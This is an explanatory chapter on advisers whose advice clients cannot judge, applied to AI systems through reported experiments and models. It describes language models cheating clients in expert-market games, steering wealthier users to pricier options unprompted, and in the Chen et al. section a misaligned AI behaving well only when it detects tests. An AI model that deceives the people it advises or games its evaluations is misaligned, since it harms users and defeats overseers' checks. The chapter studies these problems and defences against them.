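If nobody can judge an adviser's advice, the informed share α is zero. Honesty requires α*L* to be at least (1 − α)*g*. When α is zero, this reduces to 0 ≥ *g*, so no potential loss *L*, however large, deters an adviser who gains even slightly from misleading people.

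Human experts will probably catch some bad advice but miss most of it. The mechanic who gained 2 from each successful deception and lost 18 from each failed one stayed honest if he expected to be caught at least 10 percent of the time. Suppose now that all his clients are experts, but his tricks are so subtle that each expert notices only 5 percent of them. That is too few to keep him honest, so he misleads everyone even though the informed share is, in a sense, 100 percent.

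| Share of bad advice that experts notice | Loss needed to deter an adviser who gains 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 5% | 38 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 |
| 0% | No loss is enough |

Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if the adviser, or the company behind it, has that much to lose.

Some protections don't require anyone to judge the advice. A client who doesn't understand coolers can still hold an adviser liable if the car won't run. A client who can see an adviser's objectives may also be able to avoid a dishonest adviser before hearing any advice. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have tested both protections.

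### Language models as mechanics

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used nearly the same market, with the same values and costs, as the student experiment that supplied the numbers for the leaking cooler. Four experts posted prices, and each of four clients either chose an expert or stayed away and earned 1.6. They met only once. In some markets all the players were people. In others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, played the experts, with instructions to maximise the earnings of the person it represented.

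| Experts | Rule | Clients who chose an expert | Total earned by four clients | Total earned by four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude | None | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Human | Liability | 78% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude | Liability | 78% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Without liability, Claude always supplied the cheap treatment and charged 5, the price of the expensive one. Since the cheap treatment works half the time, clients who chose Claude earned nothing on average, less than those who avoided it. Four clients who all stayed away would have earned 6.4 between them. Liability made people as willing to use Claude as to use a human expert, but Claude set higher prices and kept more of the gains.

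The human experts treated their clients better than Claude did because most were honest at their own expense. Only about 30 percent planned to cheat even one of their four clients. But the comparison is unfair to Claude in one respect, because the people could decide how selfish to be, while Claude was given instructions. In a separate set of markets where Claude played both the experts and the clients, Erlei also tried giving the experts no objective, and they still tended to cheat. Clients in those markets always chose an expert when liability applied and never did otherwise.

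One of Erlei's results undermines the proof that prices alone can keep an expert honest, which assumes that an expert who earns the same from both treatments will provide the right one. Erlei gave Claude the records of 300 decisions by human clients in a market where clients could verify the treatment. Claude then set prices of 4 and 8, which gave it the same mark-up on both treatments, and two-thirds of clients chose it, the same proportion as chose human experts. It gave all of them the cheaper treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so.

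A client who trusted those prices expected to gain 4 on average but gained 1, less than they would have gained by staying away. Equal mark-ups remove one reason to cheat, but a client can rely on them only if the expert has no other reason to cheat and doesn't cheat without a reason. People mostly meet that condition, but a client can't tell from the prices whether a language model does.

### Showing clients the objective

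Erlei then let human experts decide whether to hand over their pricing and treatment to Claude. Most did, and more did so when they could also choose its objective. They could tell it to maximise their own earnings, to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client, or to care only about fairness between the two, or they could give it no objective. The first two were the most popular, and about a fifth chose fairness. Some clients could see the objective and others could not. These were the results when neither liability nor verifiability applied:

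| Claude's objective | Could clients see it? | Clients who chose an expert | Average earned by a client | Average earned by an expert | Share of the maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 74% |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Always selfish | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Always selfish | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% |

When experts could choose Claude's objective, showing it to clients reduced the share of experts who chose a selfish Claude from 53 to 11 percent and raised the share who chose one that maximised combined earnings from 20 to 58 percent. When every Claude was selfish, showing the objective raised the human experts' share of clients from 20 to 53 percent. Clients could judge treatments no better than before, and needed only to read a line stating the adviser's objective and be free to choose another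 adviser.

Experts may not disclose objectives voluntarily. As the last row of the table shows, they earned more with a selfish Claude whose objective was hidden than under any other arrangement in this market, partly because its low prices attracted clients who would have done better to stay away.

Visible objectives raised the market's efficiency by about 20 percentage points, compared with 35 for liability. But the clients in this experiment could rely on what they saw, because Erlei showed them the instruction Claude had received, and Claude mostly followed it. A company that publishes its chatbot's instructions reveals only part of what determines how the chatbot behaves. The rest comes from training, which may leave a system with unintended tendencies that aren't in its instructions, such as undertreating people for no gain, as Claude did.

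Clients can also misread an objective that sounds generous. A Claude that maximised combined earnings gave clients the right treatment. But when it played both expert and client in a market with liability, it overcharged 92 percent of the time, because overcharging moves money from client to expert without changing the total.

### When the clients are language models too

People may increasingly use AI systems to shop for them, and those systems might spot dishonest experts better than people do. Erlei and Meub (2026) tested this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. The model played all four experts and all four clients, either once or for 16 rounds.

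In the single-round markets without rules, clients chose only experts instructed to maximise combined earnings. Experts given selfish instructions or no objective planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one every time. When experts were liable, every client entered the market.

The experts cut their prices over the 16 rounds, and after three or four rounds nearly all clients were buying. The selfish experts went on cheating almost without exception. The clients saw their earnings after each round, so they could usually tell when a treatment had failed. But they paid attention mainly to the price and returned whenever it was low enough. An expert who was caught therefore lost very little, and *L* was close to zero, as it was for the bank with the penalty fees.

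Reputation helped clients only sometimes. Erlei and Meub let clients in half of the markets recognise individual experts from one round to the next. When experts had no stated objective, this raised the four clients' total earnings over 16 rounds from 103 to 184. When experts were selfish, it lowered those earnings from 160 to 55, less than the 102 clients would have earned by never buying anything. In the experiment with students, by contrast, reputation reduced overcharging.

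The experts' instructions mattered much more than rules or reputation in these longer markets. On average, markets reached about 31 percent of full efficiency with selfish experts, 83 percent with experts instructed to be fair, and 88 percent with experts instructed to maximise combined earnings. However, the experts who maximised combined earnings often sold below cost, which no business could afford for long.

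These markets are better evidence about how language models play a game than about how they advise people. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", and told each player to find a strategy and stay in character. A model that cheats Player B might still give a patient honest advice, just as someone who bluffs at poker can be an honest dentist. The clients' behaviour is perhaps more worrying, because somebody who sends an AI system to shop for repairs wants it to notice what these clients ignored.

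### A chatbot told which fund to promote

In Erlei's experiment, clients who saw the objective could go to another expert. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied people who had only one adviser and had to decide how much to believe it.

Participants first decided how much to invest in each period and then chose between two providers of index funds. Both funds tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Suppose one provider charges 1 per purchase and takes 5 percent of the fund at the end, while the other charges 4 and takes 2 percent. If you invest *x* each time, your final wealth is proportional to (*x* − 1) × 0.95 with the first provider and (*x* − 4) × 0.98 with the second. The first is better if *x* is below 99 and the second if it is above 99, whatever happens to the index. One provider is therefore the wrong choice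 for each investor, and anyone can calculate which, but most people don't.

A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had to promote a provider chosen at random. Compared with having no advice, the share of investors who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

Some participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. In those sessions, another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor picked the promoted provider. The chatbot was just as persuasive as before. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2026 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, in which telling shoppers that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell it.

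These results are consistent with Erlei's. His clients could compare advisers with different objectives, so they could use those objectives to decide whom to avoid. An investor who learns that a bank wants to sell a particular fund can't conclude that the fund is bad, and in this experiment it could just as well have been the good one. An investor who distrusted the chatbot still had to choose a provider and still found the fees confusing.

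Greubel and colleagues also tested human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. These advisers swayed investors in the same directions as the bank's chatbot, but less strongly. Investors chose correctly 9.9 points more often with the chatbot than with a human when the adviser promoted the better provider, and 13.6 points less often when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who said they worked in finance came closer to the chatbot's influence but didn't match it.

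It is not clear what made the chatbot more persuasive. It wrote longer messages, but it used much the same arguments as people did and made clear recommendations about as often. When Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation, its ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of those conversations, and it may have rated its own style more highly.

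Persuasiveness is a separate danger from hidden knowledge. The chatbot knew nothing about the two providers that the investor couldn't have worked out. Its arguments still persuaded people who could in principle have been informed, so far fewer people may check a piece of advice than are able to.

### Limiting what an untrusted adviser can use

A principal who can't find out whether an AI system is on her side can still limit how much depends on it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how to do this when the AI is either aligned and wants what she wants, or misaligned and wants the opposite.

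A hospital must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows from past data that 40 in 100 patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Without further information it treats nobody, since treating everyone would help 40 and harm 60.

The hospital can let the AI look at another trait of the patients, such as their diet or the timing of their symptoms, and ask how that trait relates to the need for treatment. The hospital knows how common the trait is, but only the AI knows what it means medically. An aligned AI answers truthfully, but a misaligned one can give any answer that fits the hospital's records. An answer that contradicted the records would reveal that the AI is misaligned.

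Suppose the 40 patients with the trait are exactly the ones who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital treats them and gains 40. A misaligned AI reports that none of these 40 need treatment but two-thirds of the other 60 do. This claim agrees with the records because two-thirds of 60 is also 40. The hospital treats all 60, none of whom needed it, and loses 60.

The hospital can reduce the danger by choosing a rarer trait. If only 19 patients have it, a misaligned AI can still get those 19 treated needlessly. To get the other 81 treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them, more than 40 patients, need treatment, and the hospital knows that is false.

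| What the AI can use | Best outcome per 100 patients | Worst outcome per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A trait shared by 19 patients | +19 | −19 |
| A trait shared by 40 patients | +40 | −60 |

The best policy depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned. If the hospital weighs the best and worst outcomes by their probabilities, it should choose the common trait when the chance of misalignment is below about a third, the rare trait when it is between a third and a half, and no AI when it is above a half.

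If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two-thirds do, the hospital no longer needs the middle option. When 30 patients in 100 need treatment, an AI given a trait shared by 30 can help or harm at most 30, because it could never get the other 70 treated. The hospital should choose that trait if the AI is more likely to be aligned than not, and otherwise give the AI nothing. A hospital that refused to risk mistreating more than 10 patients in 100 could still let the AI pick out 10.

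Fudenberg and Liang find that a hospital treating several groups of patients should become cautious about them in stages. It doesn't need to use rare traits for groups in which fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment. Among the other groups, it should switch to rare traits first where the share needing treatment is furthest from half. If 65 percent of a group need treatment, the hospital can let the AI single out 30 percent of the patients and still limit the harm. If 52 percent need it, the AI can single out only 4 percent, so switching loses nearly all of the AI's usefulness. Once the AI is more likely than not to be misaligned, the hospital should stop using it entirely.

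Using an AI that is 45 percent likely to be malicious sounds reckless for a hospital, and it is justified here by the assumption that a needless treatment does exactly as much harm as a necessary one does good. If a needless treatment did nine times as much harm, the hospital should stop using the AI once the chance of misalignment exceeded one in ten. This threshold, 1/(1 + 9), has the same form as the one for informed clients, but here the hospital is deciding whether to trust the adviser.

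Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital limit how much a trait could reveal. If at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital is moderately worried about the AI, it should look for evidence that can prove that someone needs treatment but never that someone doesn't. Patients without such evidence all go into one large group, and the hospital treats none of them because it knows that most don't need treatment.

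Letting an untrusted adviser influence only a few decisions works even when α is zero, because it doesn't require anyone to judge the advice. It does require reliable records, since a misaligned AI has more room to lie if the hospital is wrong about how many patients need treatment. The hospital also knows that the AI can influence only whether each patient is treated, so the AI can't take the unforeseen actions that Hanson's critics raised as a problem. This restriction is realistic for a system that only sorts patients, but not for one that writes software or sends emails on the hospital's behalf.

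### Different advice for different users

The misaligned AI in that model harms its principal deliberately. An AI system can also treat people differently without being told to and without gaining from it, and the people affected may never find out.

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to act as personal assistants and recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. The 32 imaginary users differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, but made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The assistants could look up a user's profile or read the user's emails.

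Eight of the 13 assistants recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of decision with reliable data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest difference. On average, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and the insurance cost $284 more a month. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the differences were $92 and $122. Higher prices for wealthy users accounted for most of the gap. Compared with flights recommended to users about whom the assistants knew nothing, those recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more and those recommended to poor users cost $51 less.

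Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users may sometimes be good service, since they often want a more comfortable seat, but not when they have asked for the cheapest flight. When asked for the cheapest flight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The difference was about $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The assistants rarely mentioned that they had considered anything other than price.

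Users can't easily prevent this by keeping their finances private. Hiding the financial part of the profile removed most of the difference, but an assistant that reads a user's inbox can infer wealth from a message about a pension or an investment account. When the assistants had only the emails, about a third of the difference in flight prices remained on average. Hiding other details sometimes increased the difference. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see a user's job, the difference in insurance prices grew by 40 percent.

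Naming a maximum price worked much better than asking for something cheap. It almost eliminated the difference for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mentioning a price had a similar effect for the women who asked garages for quotes.

The users and emails in this study were invented, and each conversation lasted only one turn. The study also can't show that wealthy users were worse off, except when they had asked for the cheapest option. But it does show how differences in conduct can stay hidden. A user who asks for the cheapest flight can check the list and find a $91 ticket, but one who just needs to get to Chicago sees five reasonable suggestions. The pattern appears only when someone compares the suggestions given to different users.

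The mechanic cheated clients who seemed ignorant because he earned more that way. These assistants earned no commission, so *g* was zero, and on the usual calculation even the smallest chance of losing a user should have deterred them from giving bad advice. But that calculation assumes that the adviser weighs gains against losses, and an assistant may instead have learned to associate wealth with expensive seats. Complaints from informed users could still help everyone, but only by persuading the company to change the system.

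This isn't targeting in the earlier sense, because wealthy users are not especially likely to be ignorant. A closer case is the 2024 finding by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara that the language models they tested answered factual questions less accurately when a description of the user suggested little education or poor English. People who are less able to spot wrong answers would then get more of them, as they would from a mechanic who judges clients by their questions. The finding shows that such a difference can arise, but those models are now several generations old and current systems may not have it.

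Researchers can uncover differences like these by sending in matched pairs of users, as the experimenters in Athens did with taxi passengers. A tester can stand in for an informed client, provided that the AI treats the tester as it treats everyone else. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which a principal mixes tests with real tasks and never reveals which is which. If there are enough tests, and the AI can't remember enough to distinguish them from real tasks, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid revealing it. But some language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test may not extend to ordinary users.

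## AI advisers that can be copied

A developer trains an AI model once and then runs the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for every user. A few testers' findings about one copy therefore apply to all of them, provided the copies treat everyone alike. By contrast, the experimenters who took taxis in Athens learned about the drivers they rode with and could only guess about the rest. But copying also makes second opinions less useful, because a user who puts the same question to another copy is asking the same adviser twice.

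### Testing on behalf of everyone

A tenth of the mechanic's clients had to be informed to keep him honest, so the number of informed clients needed grew with the total. With a copied adviser, the number of tests needed to detect bad advice doesn't depend on the number of users. If a model gives bad advice in a fraction *m* of conversations, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When *m* is 1 percent, 300 tests all miss the problem about one time in twenty.

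Rare faults are harder to find. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, testers need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model holds a hundred million conversations a day, it would give that advice about a hundred times a day.

Assistants running on the same weights can still treat users differently, as those that recommended more expensive flights to wealthier users did. Testers therefore have to vary who they appear to be as well as what they ask. They also have to recognise a bad answer, which is easiest when they already know the right one. The researchers who took computers to German repair shops, for example, knew what was wrong because they had caused the fault themselves.

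Hardly any user would pay for 300 tests alone, even though the cost per user would be tiny if everyone shared it. This is the same free riding that kept the mechanic's clients from checking, on a larger scale, so somebody else has to do the testing. Outside evaluators can act as informed principals for everybody else. They include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR in the United States, and university researchers.

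How much evaluators can find depends on their access. An evaluator with an ordinary account sees what users see, but only after the model is on sale. Early access lets an evaluator warn users before anyone relies on the model, although the developer may change the model afterwards. An evaluator who can also read the hidden instructions and the training records can look for the cause of a fault and judge how far it extends. If the developer decides who gets this access, evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism in order to keep it.

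Evaluators also need a way to impose losses on a developer, since they have little business of their own to withdraw. Suppose a developer earns 2 by misleading each user if nobody finds out, and loses 18 for each user who leaves. If exposure drives every user away, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to deter the developer, as it was for the mechanic. If only a tenth of users hear the news and leave, the loss averages 1.8 per user, and the chance of exposure has to be at least 53 percent. An evaluator whose findings can delay a release or bring in a regulator can therefore achieve more than one who can only publish a report. Reporting alone may be enough for faults that earn the developer nothing.

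### Tests that an AI can't tell from real work

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show how copying an AI lets a developer mix tests with real tasks, so that a misaligned AI can't behave well only in the tests. In their model, a principal decides whether to deploy an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. She can't punish it or limit what it does afterwards. If a misaligned AI knows when it is being tested, it passes every test and then does as it likes once deployed, so testing is useless.

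But a developer can start many copies from the same state and give each one a task, without revealing whether the task is real or how many tests came before. If the AI is misaligned, every copy is then in the same position and has to behave well with the same probability, *p*, in tests and in real work.

Suppose the misaligned AI gains 9 if it misbehaves in real work, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the principal rejects it. She deploys it only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. It passes with probability *p*ᴺ and then gains 9 − 10*p* on average, so it expects

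*p*ᴺ(9 − 10*p*),

which is largest when *p* = 0.9*N*/(*N* + 1).

| Number of tests | How often a misaligned AI behaves well | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 20 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

More tests make a misaligned AI more careful, but its chance of passing still falls. It won't behave well more than 90 percent of the time, because deployment would then be worth less to it than rejection. With enough tests, the principal rejects almost every misaligned AI and keeps the aligned ones, which always behave well. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

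She can sometimes do even better by deploying misaligned AIs too. Suppose she gains 1 when an AI behaves well and loses 1 when it behaves badly, and half of all AIs are misaligned. If she screens perfectly and deploys only the aligned ones, she gains 0.5 on average. If she instead runs a very large number of tests and sets the pass mark at good behavior in just under 90 percent of them, a misaligned AI will behave just well enough to pass, both in the tests and in real work. She then gains nearly 0.8 from each misaligned AI and 1 from each aligned one, an average of almost 0.9.

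The principal may find it hard to commit to this second policy. An AI that falls slightly short of the standard is still worth deploying, so she will be tempted to accept it. If the AI expects her to give in, it has no reason to meet the standard. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can't commit can do no better than perfect screening.

If the AI remembers earlier tests, the principal can keep it from knowing when the real work starts by choosing the number of tests at random. Say she picks a number from 0 to 99. In the simplest version, a misaligned AI does best to misbehave on the first task, which is real only one time in a hundred. But when she draws a zero, she has to deploy an AI she hasn't tested, and unless she trusted it to begin with, she would rather run another test. So if she can't commit to following the draw, tests of an AI that remembers them are worthless to her.

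The tests must also look real, though imperfect ones still work if every clue the AI might see in real work also appears in some of them. Suppose real tasks always look real to the AI but only one test in a hundred does, so it can behave perfectly in the other 99. The principal in the example above then needs about 2,000 tests to reduce a misaligned AI's chance of passing to 5 percent, compared with roughly 20 if every test were a perfect imitation. No number of tests is enough if none of them looks real.

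Chen and colleagues assume that the principal can simulate the task, that nothing in the simulation has real consequences the AI cares about, and that she can tell good conduct from bad. A mathematical proof meets these conditions fairly well, but a ten-year investment plan doesn't, because nobody can grade it until the ten years are over. Credence goods pose the same problem, and copying the adviser doesn't solve it. A tester who can only compare answers with existing records would also miss the misaligned AI in Fudenberg and Liang's hospital example, because that AI kept its lies consistent with the records.

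The size of the misalignment matters too. The principal can always get good conduct from an AI that would rather behave well in real work than not work at all. However, Chen and colleagues leave out what happens after a rejection. If the developer is likely to replace a rejected AI with another that has similar aims, an AI has less to lose by misbehaving.

### How many opinions several copies are worth

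If a tester finds a fault in one copy, every other copy probably has it too. This makes testing easier, but it also makes another copy less useful to a user who wants a second opinion.

Suppose *n* advisers estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², a measure of its spread, and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel. If ρ is 1, they are the same error repeated. The variance of the average estimate adds up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of ρσ², then divides by *n*²:

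σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five opinions with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | Three opinions are worth | Five are worth | A hundred are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
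| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

However many advisers the user consults, their opinions are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. The formula also leaves out any bias the advisers share. If they all overestimate by 10, so does their average.

### Shared errors in models from different developers

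Asking a model from another company instead of another copy may help users less than they expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events that people had already forecast on the website Metaculus. The models came from three developers and are now several generations old. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent opinions. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

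A correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads have identical errors on every toss, a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. But luck can't explain all of the models' errors, because the human forecasters as a group did much better on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so asking all three would not remove that bias.

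*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, of 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance.

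Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who picks the two best models may therefore get opinions that are less independent than those of two mediocre models. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

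Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and each question has three wrong answers. If their errors are independent and random, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong about 2 percent of the time. Now suppose each is still 80 percent accurate, but both are wrong on 12 percent of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. When they agree, they are wrong about 9 percent of the time.

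Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants suited particular jobs, then compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, five models are worth about 1.4 independent opinions, though an odd human rating counts as an error that all the models share. In a simulation where 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead picked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the 20 percent may have been unsuitable, but the rest could not rely on a second employer to correct the first one's mistake.

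The same weakness affects tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Evaluators who automate grading should therefore check a sample of the grades against known answers.

A human expert may be a more independent source, unless the expert has asked the same model. Spiro tested whether forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They did, but no more than expected if people and models were both getting closer to the truth. The test was too weak to rule out some influence, and people on a forecasting website are probably less inclined than most to copy a chatbot's answer.

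### Competition between misaligned advisers

Advisers who are all biased can still be useful together if their biases differ, as the engineer's and the treasurer's did. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems from competing developers. Each developer has its own aims and decides in advance how its system will respond to anything a user might say. The user knows how each system will respond, talks to the systems and then acts.

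Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's benefit from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be what system *i* or its developer gets out of it. The main condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. In words, some weighted average of the systems' interests matches the user's interests to within a small error, ε. No single system has to come close.

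Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective includes good treatment for patients but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose drug A would do a patient 80 units of good and drug B would do 70. If each system adds 20 to the value of its sponsor's drug, A's system values the two drugs at 100 and 70, and B's system values them at 80 and 90. The averages are 90 and 80, each 10 more than the benefit to the patient. Setting *c* to −10 removes this difference, so ε is zero.

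Collina and colleagues prove three results about what happens in equilibrium, when no developer can gain by changing its own system.

- If a single perfectly aligned system could show the user her best action, she does almost as well with the misaligned ones. She loses at most 2ε.
- If an aligned system could only give her good estimates of what each action is worth, she still does nearly as well, provided she reports her own estimates honestly and usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best. This result also needs her information and the systems' information to overlap enough that each is less valuable once she has the other.
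- If she evaluates all the systems first and then uses only the best one, she again loses at most 2ε compared with an aligned system. This holds even if an aligned system could not have told her the best action.

The proofs share one idea. If one of the drug companies made its system completely honest, the doctor would learn the best treatment, whichever company it was. In equilibrium neither company gains by doing this, so the average of their interests doesn't rise. Because that average rises and falls with the patient's benefit, the patient wouldn't gain either. The doctor must therefore already be choosing as well as she would with honest advice.

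### When the advisers share a bias

In a variant of this example, the drug companies are replaced by two pharmacy chains that profit equally from both drugs. Each chain's system assigns any drug a value 20 higher than its benefit to the patient. The doctor can also recommend rest, which is best for this patient and earns the chains nothing.

| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Value to either system | Any weighted average |
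|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Second drug | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Rest | 85 | 85 | 85 |

No choice of weights helps, because both systems have the same objective. The best constant is −10, which leaves both drugs 10 too high and rest 10 too low, so ε is 10. The theorems then guarantee only that the patient will lose no more than 20, which is no protection because even the worst treatment is only 15 worse than the best. If the doctor would prescribe the first drug by default, neither chain gains by telling her about rest, and both can keep quiet.

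Adding a system from a third pharmacy chain would change nothing, but adding one from an insurer that overvalued rest by 20 would solve the problem. Giving the insurer's system half the total weight would make the average 10 too high for all three treatments.

Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise by accident. If every developer aims for a perfectly aligned system and misses in its own random direction, the misses should average out. By their formula, about 355 systems would guarantee this for three treatments and ten possible illnesses, with an error of 10 on a scale of 100 and 95 percent confidence. Fewer systems might be enough, but there are fewer than 355 leading developers. The formula also assumes that the misses are independent and average zero. If developers train on similar data and reward similar answers, their systems may share a bias that averaging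 doesn't remove.

### How well the idea does in experiments

To see how often a good weighted average exists, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios as an "everyday person" and treated those scores as the user's views. They then reworded the instruction in 100 ways to produce imperfect imitations of the user. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single imitation. For film ratings, where the user's views were the average ratings of real people, it reduced the error by about 70 to 75 percent. A plain average was much less accurate than the best weighted combination, and for films it was also less accurate than the best single imitation.

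The researchers found the weights by comparing the imitations with the user's known views. This is a fair test of the theorems' condition, which requires only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them. But it doesn't give users a way to combine advice on questions they can't answer themselves. All 100 imitations also came from the same model, given different instructions. A better test used nine models and real people's answers to opinion surveys. The best combination again came closer to each person's views than the best single model did.

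Collina and colleagues then calculated what would happen in small markets of up to six competing systems, using some invented preferences and some drawn from the film ratings. The user never did worse than the theorems guarantee, and usually did better. Adding a second system often improved the user's result by a large amount. The calculations assume perfectly strategic advisers, and nobody has yet shown that real developers or their systems behave this way.

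Having several advisers isn't enough if they ignore each other. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, and a defence lawyer, who always wants an acquittal. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who thinks the judge hears nobody else says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who thinks the same admits guilt for half of his guilty clients and claims innocence for everyone else. His claims of innocence are then just convincing enough for the judge to acquit. She reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer. If the lawyers took each other into account, she would be right every time.

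### What the user has to know already

The proofs of the theorems depend on the user either knowing how each system behaves before she relies on it, or evaluating them all and picking the best. A drug company would gain nothing by making its system honest if doctors couldn't tell, because they would treat its advice the same as before. Competition between AI advisers therefore requires an informed principal from the start.

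Outside evaluators could fill that role by publishing how each system behaves. Every copy of a system runs on the same weights, so one careful evaluation could serve many users. It would serve them equally well only if they wanted the same things, which is true by definition in the model because it has a single user. A hospital trying to avoid lawsuits, for example, might rank the same systems in the opposite order from a patient who wants to avoid surgery.

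## Advisers rewarded for approval and engagement

A hospital can rank competing AI systems by their effect on patients only if somebody measures that effect. Developers often measure whether people liked the answer, which is easier. After a language model learns to write by predicting text, its developer trains it further on people's judgements so that it gives more of the kinds of answer they approve of. Some judgements come from paid raters and others from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company may also track how often users return and how long they stay.

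Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a flattering but misleading answer raises the chance of a thumbs-up by *b* = 0.3 when the user is uninformed and lowers it by *a* = 0.6 when the user is informed. By the same calculation as for the mechanic, training favours honesty only if the informed share is at least

*b* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.3 / 0.9,

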